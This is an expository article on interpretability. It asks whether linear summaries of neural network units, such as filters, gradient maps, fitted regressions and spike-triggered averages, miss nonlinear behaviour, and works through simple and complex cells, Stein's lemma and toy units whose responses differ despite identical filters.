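# Whether linear summaries of neural network units miss nonlinear behaviour that matters for interpretability

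## Units, filters, responses and attributions: the terms of the question

An artificial neural network performs simple calculations in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the previous layer. A unit is an element of the network that produces a single number for each input. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often starts with single units because a whole network is too large to understand directly. Even AlexNet, an early image classifier with only eight layers, has 60 million parameters, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty with living cells for much longer, and much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscience.

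A researcher could describe a unit a few layers into an image network by drawing its filter, a picture in which light pixels push the unit's response up and dark pixels push it down. The picture might show an upright light stripe between two dark ones. The researcher could also feed the network gratings (patterns of parallel light and dark bars) at every angle and plot the unit's response against the angle. The plot might peak at vertical and drop to zero at horizontal.

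The picture and the plot seem to agree, and for some units the plot adds almost nothing to the picture, but for others it adds a good deal. A different unit could have the same light stripe in its picture and yet respond just as strongly when the bars move sideways, so that dark falls where light was. The picture can't capture this behaviour because it gives every pixel one fixed weight. The question is when such a picture is enough to know what a unit does, and when it omits something that matters for understanding the network.

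### The vocabulary, on one small example

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy layer that receives three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The unit then applies an activation function, a fixed rule that converts the weighted sum into the unit's output. Here the function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is also 0.666. Another unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is −3.018, so its output is 0.

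A weighted sum is linear, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the sum, and that adding two sets of inputs gives the total of their separate sums. The rectifier is not linear. If every input to the first unit changes sign, the unit's output becomes 0, whereas a linear unit would give −0.666.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a set of weights slides across the picture and produces a map of outputs called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree on whether "neuron" means the whole channel or one position in it. A unit is a channel at one position, so it gives one number per input.

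A linear summary is any description of a unit that gives each input dimension, or each earlier unit, one fixed weight. For the toy unit, the list (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) is a linear summary with respect to the layer below. Several activation functions lie between the pixels and a unit deep in a network, so the network has no ready-made list of weights connecting the two. A researcher has to construct one, for instance by taking a gradient or by fitting weights to recorded responses.

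The case in which a filter comes closest to a full description is the linear-nonlinear unit, which applies one filter and then one fixed curve:

$$r(x) = G(w \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ the filter, $w \cdot x$ the weighted sum and $G$ the curve. The toy unit has this form, with the rectifier as $G$. Osindero (2004), in *Contrastive Topographic Models*, uses an equation of this form, with time added, as a good first account of many cells early in the visual pathway. The form is restrictive because any two inputs with the same weighted sum must produce the same response. Together, $w$ and $G$ describe the unit completely. Many units in current networks do not have this form, including the gated neurons of language models, which multiply one weighted sum of the input by a nonlinear function of another.

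The term "receptive field" has several meanings. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) define it in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence a cell's firing. In that sense, the receptive field of a first-layer unit with a three-by-three set of weights is a patch of nine pixels. Osindero uses the term for a characterisation of how inputs map onto the response, which in practice often means the filter. Barrett and colleagues observe that it is often used for the stimulus that drives the cell most strongly. A text that switches between these meanings can easily assume what it ought to test. The region is the safest meaning because it implies nothing about how the unit combines the inputs inside it.

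A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one varied property of the stimulus, such as the grating angle in the plot above. It shows the unit's actual behaviour, including nonlinear effects, but only for the stimuli tested, so a curve measured with gratings does not show how the unit responds to photographs of faces.

The preferred stimulus is the input that drives a unit most strongly. Feucht and Bau trace its use in deep networks to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed searching for

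$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the unit's response and $\rho$ fixes the overall strength of the input. (Without that limit, the response of many units would grow for as long as someone turned up the contrast.) In a network trained on handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves for early units and entire digits for late ones. For a linear-nonlinear unit whose curve rises, the preferred stimulus is simply the filter, scaled to the permitted strength.

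"Baseline" can refer to a response or an input. A unit's baseline response is its response to no stimulus or to a neutral one. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, measured it in cats by recording while the screen was a uniform grey. A researcher can tell from a cell's firing rate that a stimulus is suppressing it only if the cell fires at rest, because the rate cannot fall below zero. A baseline input is a reference input, such as an all-black image, with which a researcher compares the input of interest.

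Linear attribution divides a unit's response to one input into additive contributions from the parts of that input, measured against a baseline input. With all zeros as the baseline, the contributions to the toy unit's response are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the third input accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. With a baseline of (0.2, 0.4, 0), the third input accounts for the entire difference in response, because it is the only one that changed. The three products for the layer's other unit add up to −3.018, but its response is 0, so any additive attribution needs a rule for handling the part that the rectifier removed.

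### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel found an example in nature of the gap between filter and behaviour. They recorded from cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. Of 303 cells, they classified 233 as simple and 70 as complex.

Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if it met four conditions. Its receptive field divided into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. Light added up within each region, so a large spot had more effect than a small one. The two kinds of region opposed each other, so light over the entire field produced little or no response. Finally, a map of the regions, made with small spots, usually allowed Hubel and Wiesel to predict the response to other shapes, at least qualitatively. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that just covered the central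 region, and turning it by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. This behaviour is close to that of a linear-nonlinear unit, which applies one filter with positive and negative areas and then a threshold.

Hubel and Wiesel could not predict the responses of complex cells from maps made with small spots, because the spots often had no effect or produced mixed responses all over the field. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, they found that a thin horizontal slit influenced its firing, and that the slit's exact position hardly mattered as long as it stayed horizontal and within a field three degrees across.

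Gratings make the difference precise. The phase of a grating is the position of its light and dark bars within one cycle of the pattern. A simple cell responds only at some phases, while *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes complex cells as responding strongly over a wide range of them. (V1 is the primary visual cortex.) As a smooth grating slides across any filter, the weighted sum alternates between positive and negative, so it must be zero at some phase. A blank screen also gives a weighted sum of zero. At that phase, a linear-nonlinear unit therefore responds to the grating exactly as it does to a blank screen, whatever its curve, so a cell that responds at every phase cannot be a linear-nonlinear unit.

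Two filters are enough to solve the problem. The standard description is the energy model, which comes from Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*. They wanted to explain how people see motion, so their filters extend over time as well as space, but the idea works equally well for still images:

$$E(x) = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

The filters $w_1$ and $w_2$ have the same orientation and stripe width, but their stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. For a matching grating at phase $\varphi$, one weighted sum is $A\cos\varphi$ and the other is $A\sin\varphi$, where $A$ depends on the contrast. Since $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$, the response is $A^2$ at every phase. Both sums shrink as the grating rotates away from the preferred orientation, so the response remains selective for orientation.

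Some nonlinearity is essential, but it doesn't have to be squaring. *Object recognition in primates* describes a model complex cell that sums the rectified outputs of four simple cells, which are identical except that their phases are a quarter-cycle apart. By the same trigonometry, its response to a matching grating varies only between $A$ and about $1.4A$. Without the rectifiers, the four outputs would sum to zero, because filters half a cycle apart give equal and opposite outputs.

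The energy model also shows how an image of a unit's preferred stimulus can mislead. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equally strong and orthogonal ($w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$), the unit has no single preferred stimulus, because either filter drives it to its maximum, as does any blend of the two at the same overall strength. A search for the preferred stimulus will stop at one of these, depending largely on where it started, and return a striped patch that could equally have come from a simple cell.

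It is less certain that simple and complex cells are two separate kinds. Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of their simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they allowed that some of these might have turned out complex on closer study. Later researchers replaced their partly subjective tests with a ratio, which divides how much a cell's firing rises and falls as a grating drifts past by its average firing. Across many cells the ratio forms two clusters, but this may not mean that there are two kinds of cell. According to Osindero, Mechler and Ringach showed in 2002 that a nonlinearity acting on a single population, whose underlying properties form one cluster, could produce the same two clusters.

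Nguyen and colleagues tested whether simple and complex cells are separate types or ends of a spectrum, using a model that can describe both. The model applies one filter at many positions, passes each result through a function with slope 1 for positive values and an adjustable slope $\alpha$ for negative values, and sums the results over a region. At $\alpha = 1$ the function is linear and the model reduces to a linear-nonlinear unit, the usual description of a simple cell. At $\alpha = 0$ the function is a rectifier and the model behaves like a complex cell. When they fitted the model to recordings from cats that viewed thousands of natural images, the values of $\alpha$ covered a continuous range. This favours a spectrum, with "simple" and "complex" still useful as names for its two ends, although the model assumes that all of a cell's subunits share one filter.

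### What a description is for

People who study units want a description to serve at least three purposes, and serving one well is weak evidence that it serves the others.

One use of a unit's summary is to predict how the unit will respond to untested inputs. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their model to natural images and then used it to predict tuning curves for gratings, which it did well for most cells. Predicting responses to natural images from responses to gratings is harder. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* cites recordings in which single V1 neurons respond to natural images in ways that their responses to gratings would not have suggested. A tuning curve can therefore be accurate for the stimuli used to measure it but predict responses to other stimuli poorly.

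When units are sorted into kinds, a filter may describe one property correctly and be useless for another. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the filter determines a cell's preferred orientation, but $\alpha$ determines where it falls between simple and complex. Two cells with the same filter can therefore be at opposite ends of that range. The filters alone could be enough to count the vertical detectors in a network, but not to tell which of them tolerate a shift in position.

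The third job is to explain what the unit contributes to the network's output. The direct test is ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring how much worse the network performs. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers by Morcos and others, who compared the damage from removing a unit with its class selectivity, a measure of how strongly the unit favours one category of image. Units with no clear preference were about as likely to be important as units with an obvious one. But overall accuracy can hide the effect of a unit that matters a great deal for a single category. When Zhou and colleagues looked instead at the category whose accuracy fell most, they found a weak relationship between selectivity and damage, with a correlation of roughly 0.2 in magnitude. Feucht and Bau describe a more striking individual case, in which removing one unit that responds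 to snow lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

Class selectivity is calculated from a unit's measured responses rather than its filter, and recording those responses may not reveal the unit's function. A linear attribution, by contrast, can account exactly for a unit's response to one photograph without showing how the unit would respond to another.

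## Four ways to summarise a unit linearly, and when they agree

A researcher can compute a linear filter for a unit deep in a network in four ways: multiply the weights along the connections that lead to the unit, take the derivative of its response at one input, fit a linear regression to its responses over many inputs, or average the inputs that made it respond. For many units, all four methods give the same filter up to an overall scale. Some brief calculus shows why they agree and where to expect exceptions.

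### Multiplied weights and gradients

The weights of a first-layer unit apply directly to the pixels, so they are already a filter. For a unit higher up, the simplest approach is to multiply the weights along every path from a pixel to the unit and then add up the paths. If the matrix $L_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$, with one row per unit, this amounts to multiplying the matrices:

$$W = L_n L_{n-1} \cdots L_1$$

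Each row of $W$ is a filter for one unit in layer $n$. This filter would describe the unit exactly if the layers had no activation functions between them.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) call these products "expanded weights" and use them to study InceptionV1, an image classifier. The largest weights into one of its units come from several units that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding those weights by one more layer shows that their combined effect is to make the unit respond to an absence of colour at the centre of its patch.

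Expanded weights fail for another unit in the same network, a boundary detector. It responds to a border between fine texture and a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on, because it combines units that prefer texture on one side with units that prefer it on the other. A texture unit two layers back excites some of these intermediate units and inhibits others. Texture can therefore excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the context, but these opposing paths cancel in the expanded weights, so texture appears to have no effect.

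The smallest example of this cancellation is the function $|a|$ of a single number $a$, which is the sum of two rectifiers, $\max(0, a) + \max(0, -a)$. One path has weight 1 and the other has weight −1, so the expanded weight is 0, even though the response changes whenever the size of $a$ does.

The gradient avoids this problem by taking into account which paths are open. It is the list of derivatives of the response with respect to each pixel, taken at a reference input $x_0$, and a gradient map is this list drawn as a picture. Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues (2017), in *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models*, work out the gradient for models of the visual system that alternate linear and nonlinear steps. By the chain rule, the gradients of the units in layer $n$ are the rows of

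$$J(x_0) = D_n L_n D_{n-1} L_{n-1} \cdots D_1 L_1$$

where $D_i$ contains the slopes of the nonlinear step in layer $i$ at that input. A rectifier has slope 1 when its weighted sum is positive and slope 0 when it is negative. In a network of rectifiers, the gradient therefore adds up only the paths on which every unit is active at $x_0$, whereas the expanded weights add up all of them. (Voss and colleagues in fact compute expanded weights as gradients, after swapping each nonlinear operation for the closest linear one.) For $|a|$, the gradient is 1 at $a = 1$ and −1 at $a = -1$. Both are correct, but only near the input in question.

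The researcher has to choose the reference input. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, used a blank image when they compared trained image networks with the retina and visual cortex. They justified the comparison by noting that the gradient is equivalent to what physiologists measure in living cells, for very faint noise around the blank image.

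### Fitted filters and spike-triggered averages

Nobody can differentiate a living cell, but a researcher can show it many stimuli, record its responses and look for the weights that predict them best. Linear regression chooses $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise the average of $(r(x) - w \cdot x - b)^2$. Setting the derivatives of this error to zero gives

$$w_{\text{fit}} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(x, r)$$

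Here $\mathrm{cov}(x, r)$ lists how strongly each pixel varies together with the response, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in most images tend to be bright together, so without the inverse of $\Sigma$, a pixel that has no influence on the unit would get a nonzero weight because its neighbour does.

The spike-triggered average is simpler. The experimenter collects the stimuli that came just before each spike, averages them, and subtracts the average of all the stimuli. An artificial unit gives a number rather than spikes, so each input counts in proportion to the response:

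$$w_{\text{STA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,r]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} - \mathbb{E}[x] = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, r)}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. Apart from the division by the average response, this is the fitted filter without the correction $\Sigma^{-1}$. In white noise, every pixel varies independently and by the same amount, so the correction only divides by a constant and the two summaries are proportional. When the stimuli are correlated, the summaries are not proportional, and the uncorrected average is broader than the cell's true filter. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* illustrates this with a model simple cell.

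### Why Gaussian inputs make them agree

It is less obvious that a regression, which uses responses to widely scattered inputs, should have anything to do with a derivative. The link is Stein's lemma. Suppose that the input is a single number $a$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the Gaussian density $p$ is $p'(a) = -(a - \mu)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, r) = \int (a-\mu)\, r(a)\, p(a)\, da = -\sigma^2 \int r(a)\, p'(a)\, da = \sigma^2 \int r'(a)\, p(a)\, da$$

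The last step is integration by parts, with nothing left over at the ends because the Gaussian density vanishes there. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the regression slope on the left and the average derivative on the right. The same argument works with many pixels and any invertible covariance matrix:

$$w_{\text{fit}} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(x, r) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla r(x)]$$

For Gaussian inputs, then, the fitted filter is the gradient averaged over those inputs.

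*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) used this result to connect two methods for explaining a model's output on one input. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the input and averages the gradient over them, while C-LIME fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on such copies. Given the same Gaussian noise and enough copies, the two methods give identical answers. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of dimensions itself for C-LIME. In experiments both needed far fewer copies than these bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad still converged faster. This is a good reason to use a network's derivatives when they are available. A physiologist doesn't have access to a neuron's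 derivatives, so has to use regression and collect more samples.

As the noise shrinks, the noisy inputs get closer to the reference input, and their average gradient approaches the gradient at that input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove this limit for SmoothGrad in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, and the equivalence that Lindsey and colleagues rely on also depends on it. But very faint noise is not always desirable. Agarwal and colleagues show that the averaged gradient changes from one input to the next at a rate of at most $M/(2\sigma)$, where $M$ is the largest gradient of the model. Halving the noise doubles this bound, so filters for two nearly identical inputs can differ more.

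Both results need some smoothness. If the response has a kink exactly at the reference input, the limit no longer holds. For $\max(0, a)$ at $a = 0$, half of the noisy copies fall on the sloping side however small the noise is, so the average gradient stays at one half. But software usually returns 0 for the gradient at 0 itself.

A jump in the response makes the summaries disagree more. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) describes the weighted threshold unit, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so averaging gradients gives zero, whereas regression on standard Gaussian inputs gives a slope of about 0.40 for a threshold at zero. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it requires a function without jumps.

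### The linear-nonlinear unit

For a unit with one filter and one curve, $r(x) = G(w \cdot x)$, the agreement goes further. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla r(x) = G'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

so the gradient at any input is the filter $w$ multiplied by a number. An average of such gradients is also $w$ multiplied by a number, and by Stein's lemma so is the fitted filter for Gaussian inputs. In white Gaussian noise the spike-triggered average is proportional to the fitted filter, and the unit's own weights are $w$ itself. If $G$ never falls, all four summaries point in the same direction whenever they are nonzero.

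Neuroscientists rely on this result when they use white noise to map cells. *Spike-Triggered Descent* (2020) attributes the key step to Bussgang, who showed that when a Gaussian signal passes through a nonlinear curve, its correlation with the output changes only by a constant factor. The experimenter can therefore find the filter's shape without knowing the curve.

The spike-triggered average can recover the filter $w$ of a linear-nonlinear cell even when the inputs are not Gaussian. According to *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012), it is enough for the stimulus distribution to be spherically symmetric, meaning that the probability of a stimulus depends only on its overall strength. Reversing the part of a stimulus that is perpendicular to $w$ gives another stimulus with the same weighted sum and the same strength, so it produces the same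 response and is equally likely. The perpendicular parts therefore cancel in the average, leaving only the direction of $w$.

### Where the four summaries disagree

Even for this simple kind of unit, a linear summary can fail because the number that multiplies $w$ in the formula may be zero. For example, the thresholded rectifier $r = \max(0, a - 1)$ outputs 0 at $a = 0$ and still outputs 0 after a small change in $a$, so its gradient there is 0. If $a$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope is about 0.16. This is the probability that $a$ exceeds 1, since the slope is 1 above that threshold and 0 below it. A regression gives the same slope. With a standard deviation of 2, the slope would be 0.31, and with a standard deviation of one half, it would be 0.02.

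The same thing can happen in image networks. If a blank image leaves a unit well below its threshold, the gradient map at that image is zero everywhere, and someone who looked only at the map might conclude that the unit does nothing.

The square, $r = a^2$, gives a different kind of disagreement. Its slope at each point is $2a$, so the average slope over Gaussian inputs is twice their mean. For inputs centred on 0, the fitted slope is 0 because the response rises equally on both sides of 0. For the same unit with inputs centred on 1 and a variance of 1, the fitted slope is 2, and the line accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the response.

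The table adds the other summaries and the function $|a|$ from above. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and the gradient is taken at their mean.

| Response | Mean of inputs | Multiplied weights | Gradient | Fitted slope | Spike-triggered average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, a-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| $a^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a^2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $\lvert a \rvert$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

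Some of the differences are only in scale. The 0.16 and the 1.90 in the first row come from the same covariance. The regression divides it by the variance of the input, and the spike-triggered average divides it by the average response. People usually normalise a filter before plotting it, so these two would look the same. A zero is more serious because no rescaling can recover a filter from it.

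Han and colleagues prove a general version of this dependence on the inputs. They show that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple model, in practice a linear one, to a complicated function over some neighbourhood of inputs. Several of these methods attribute a single response to its inputs. They measure the function's distance from linear as the worst error of the best linear model over all possible inputs. However well a linear model fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least this distance. This is because any linear model must have an error that large at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood around that input. The result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether a filter from one set of photographs would work for another. But it means that a filter is incomplete without a description of the inputs that produced it.

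### Filters that move with the stimulus

When experimenters fit linear-nonlinear models to the output cells of the retina, the filter they infer depends on the statistics of the stimuli they use. Virgili and Marre (2025), who review such models in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, attribute this to sensory adaptation. They also report that these models sometimes work well for artificial stimuli but fail to generalise to natural scenes.

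A measured filter can shift because the cell adapts, which changes its function from stimulus to response. It can also shift when the unit stays the same, because the inputs sample different parts of its curve, as the square in the table shows. Gaussian stimuli help to separate these explanations. From one Gaussian stimulus set to another, the fitted filter of a fixed linear-nonlinear unit can change in size, and even in sign if the unit's curve both rises and falls, but not in shape. If the shape changes by more than measurement error, either the cell has adapted or it was never a linear-nonlinear unit.

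The argument is weaker for natural images, because regression can get the shape wrong even for a fixed linear-nonlinear unit. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x_1)$ and has no connection to a second input, $x_2$. Let $x_1$ be standard Gaussian and let $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1$. The two inputs are uncorrelated, so the correction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not separate them. But $x_2$ is large when $x_1$ is far from zero, so including it helps the regression fit the bend in the rectifier. The regression gives a weight of 0.50 to $x_1$ and 0.20 to $x_2$. If the unit were linear, the second weight would be zero.

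*Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* found a large error of this type in a simulated simple cell. Even with noiseless responses, the correlation-corrected spike-triggered average had a projection of only about 0.14 on the true filter, where 1 would be a perfect match. The error grew with the strength of the nonlinearity. Real images are neither Gaussian nor spherically symmetric, so a researcher who compares a filter from white noise with one from photographs can't assume that the difference comes from the cell.

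Using only Gaussian noise is not a full solution either, because it simplifies the mathematics but can miss the behaviour the researcher wants to study. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* points out that some neurons respond weakly or not at all to unstructured stimuli, and that noise may fail to engage mechanisms that depend on the structure of natural scenes.

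### Gradients and weights in layered models

A gradient involves no regression, so it avoids the problem with non-Gaussian inputs, but in a layered model it still depends on the reference input. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues describe a small model with three pixels. Its first layer raises each pixel's luminance to a power. One unit in the second layer has weights of 0.71, 0 and −0.71, so it compares the first pixel with the third. The result then passes through a curve that levels off.

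Suppose the power is one half, a square root. When all three pixels have luminance 1, the gradient before the final curve is 0.35, 0, −0.35, a balanced comparison. If the first pixel has luminance 4 instead, the gradient becomes 0.18, 0, −0.35, because the square root is flatter for bright pixels. The gradient changes shape because the square roots apply to each pixel separately, before the weighted sum. The final curve doesn't affect the shape, since it multiplies all three numbers by the same factor. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues therefore speak of stimulus-dependent receptive fields.

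One response to this dependence is to average the gradient over many realistic inputs. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for language models in 2026, does this with the derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to an intermediate layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that these derivatives are averaged across prompts and text positions, and that the resulting vectors indicate how strongly the current activation will promote each token (a word or part of a word) in the output.

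*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) interprets the lens as a global fit of the model's local linear approximations. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative also gives the best linear predictor of the output when the inputs are Gaussian, but a language model's activations may not be. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds that an average of derivatives need not resemble any of the individual derivatives. In the extreme case of $|a|$, the average gradient is 0 over inputs symmetric about zero, but the gradient at any nonzero input is 1 or −1.

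The fitted filter can also look quite unlike the unit's weights. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Kernel Similarity Matching with Hebbian Neural Networks*, trained networks of 800 units on handwritten digits. Each unit receives weighted input from the pixels and inhibition from the other units, and an exponent $\alpha$ controls how nonlinear the response to the pixels is. Luther and Seung plotted each unit's pixel weights and fitted a filter to its responses, adding a small constant to keep the matrix inverse stable. At $\alpha = 2$, whole digits began to appear in the weights, but many of the filters covered smaller regions and sometimes resembled strokes or edges. They suggest that the inhibition between units cancels part of the pixel input. They judged the difference by eye and did not test this explanation by removing the inhibitory connections.

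A mismatch between the weights and the fitted filters does not by itself show that a unit is nonlinear. At $\alpha = 1$ every unit is an exactly linear function of the pixels, but the weights still look like complicated blends of digits, while the fitted filters are finely striped patterns. Here the difference must come from the connections between units, which the weights from the pixels leave out.

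## How units with the same linear summary can respond differently

Two units can have the same linear summary, by several methods at once, and still behave differently. Four small units are enough to show this. Each receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which could be two pixels or the outputs of two earlier units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= \max(0,\, a+b) \\
B &= \max(0, a) + \max(0, b) \\
C &= \max(0,\, a+b-ab) \\
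D &= \max(0,\, a+b+2ab)
\end{aligned}
$$

A is a linear-nonlinear unit, which adds the inputs and then rectifies the sum. B rectifies the inputs individually before adding them. C and D include the product $ab$ in the sum, with a negative sign in C and a positive sign in D.

For small positive inputs, the gradient of A and B is exactly (1, 1). The gradient of C is $(1-b,\ 1-a)$ and that of D is $(1+2b,\ 1+2a)$, so at $a = b = 0.01$ they are (0.99, 0.99) and (1.02, 1.02). Gradient maps of all four would look the same. Similarly, Yu et al. (2022) note that neural circuits sometimes look linear because the signals are too small to reveal the nonlinear parts.

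The four units respond differently only when both inputs are active, so an experimenter who varies one input while the other is zero can't tell them apart, even with larger signals. When $b = 0$, all four formulas reduce to $\max(0, a)$, so the units respond identically at every intensity of $a$. The same holds for $b$ when $a = 0$.

| Inputs $(a, b)$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
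| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| (−2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each input is 0 or 1, C is a logical "or", because it gives 1 if at least one input is 1. D is closer to "and", because its response to both inputs together is four times its response to either alone. A and B differ only when the inputs have opposite signs.

### Fitting a filter to many inputs

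Fitting a linear filter to the responses over many varied inputs can also fail to distinguish A from B. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. By Stein's lemma, the fitted filter is the average gradient. A has gradient (1, 1) when $a + b$ is positive, which is half the time, and (0, 0) otherwise, so its fitted filter is (0.5, 0.5). B's slope with respect to each input is 1 when that input is positive, which is also half the time, and 0 otherwise, so its fitted filter is the same.

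The linear fit is also equally good for both units. Rectifying a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ gives a variable with variance $\sigma^2(1/2 - 1/(2\pi))$, or about $0.341\,\sigma^2$. For A, $a + b$ has variance 2, so the response has variance 0.682. B's response is the sum of two independent parts with variance 0.341 each, so its variance is also 0.682. The linear prediction $0.5a + 0.5b$ has variance 0.5, so it explains about 73 per cent of the variance in both units. A linearity score based on this percentage can't distinguish them.

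The average responses differ (0.56 for A and 0.80 for B), but adding a constant of 0.23 to A would remove that difference without making A any more like B in form. The units differ in form because of their nonlinear remainders, which are left after subtracting the linear prediction. Apart from a constant, the remainder is $|a+b|/2$ for A and $(|a|+|b|)/2$ for B. These remainders have equal variance, but their correlation is only 0.65. Second-order methods, which use products of the inputs, can tell the units apart.

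The responses of A and B still have a correlation of 0.91 on Gaussian inputs. If $a$ and $b$ come from earlier rectifiers, neither can be negative, and A and B are the same function. Their difference matters only to the extent that inputs of opposite sign occur.

C and D have fitted filters of about (0.34, 0.34) and (0.76, 0.76). These differ in size from the filters for A and B but have the same direction, so all four are identical once normalised. The two weights in each filter must be equal because swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves every unit's response unchanged.

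### The missing filter

It helps to rewrite the units in terms of the sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $d = a - b$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &= \tfrac12\left(s + |s|\right) \\
B &= \tfrac12\left(s + \max(|s|, |d|)\right) \\
C &= \max\left(0,\ s - \tfrac14(s^2 - d^2)\right) \\
D &= \max\left(0,\ s + \tfrac12(s^2 - d^2)\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum $s$ comes from the filter (1, 1), which appears in all the linear summaries. The difference $d$ comes from a second filter, (1, −1), which affects every unit except A but is missing from all the linear summaries. This is because $d$ affects the response only through its size, not its sign, so its effects cancel on average, as they do for $a^2$ when the inputs are centred on zero.

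If a unit has the form $r(x) = F(w \cdot x,\ |v \cdot x|)$ and reversing the sign of $v \cdot x$ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, regression gives zero weight to $v$, however strongly $v \cdot x$ affects the response. If $F$ is smooth in $v \cdot x$, the gradient at any input with $v \cdot x = 0$ also has no component along $v$.

Pitkow (2014) argues that classic receptive-field measurement, with its focus on linear summation, contributes little to understanding how neurons compute features. That would be too harsh for these units. The filter correctly shows that $s$ affects all of them, and for A, only the curve relating $s$ to the response remains to be found. But the filter cannot show whether a unit also depends on $d$, or in which direction.

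### Contours of equal response

An experimenter can look for a missing filter by finding inputs that give the same response. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) defines an iso-response surface as a connected set of such inputs. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, the surface becomes a contour, like a line of equal height on a map.

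For a linear-nonlinear unit, these contours are straight, because inputs with the same weighted sum form a straight line across the slice and produce the same response. The unit's curve determines how closely the contours are spaced and whether there is a region with no response, but it cannot bend them, so a unit with curved contours needs more than one filter. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so it changes direction where the contour bends. Conversely, if all the contours are straight and parallel, the response across the slice depends only on a single weighted sum.

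The contours at a response of 1 look quite different for the four units:

- For A, the contour is the straight line $a + b = 1$.
- For B, it follows the same line between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Beyond those points it turns, running down along $a = 1$ and left along $b = 1$.
- For C, it consists of the two lines $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. If one input is 1, the other has no effect.
- For D, the part in the positive quadrant is a smooth curve through (0, 1) and (1, 0) that comes closest to the origin at about (0.37, 0.37).

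*Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons* (Golden, Vilankar and colleagues, 2016) associates curvature away from the origin with greater selectivity and curvature toward it with greater tolerance. Units A to D illustrate why. Moving the input from $(t, t)$ to $(t+u,\ t-u)$, with $t$ positive, leaves the sum at $2t$, so A's response doesn't change. While the responses are positive, C gives $2t - t^2 + u^2$ and D gives $2t + 2t^2 - 2u^2$, so C responds more and D responds less as the input moves further from the filter's direction. B stays at $2t$ until one input becomes negative, and then its response rises.

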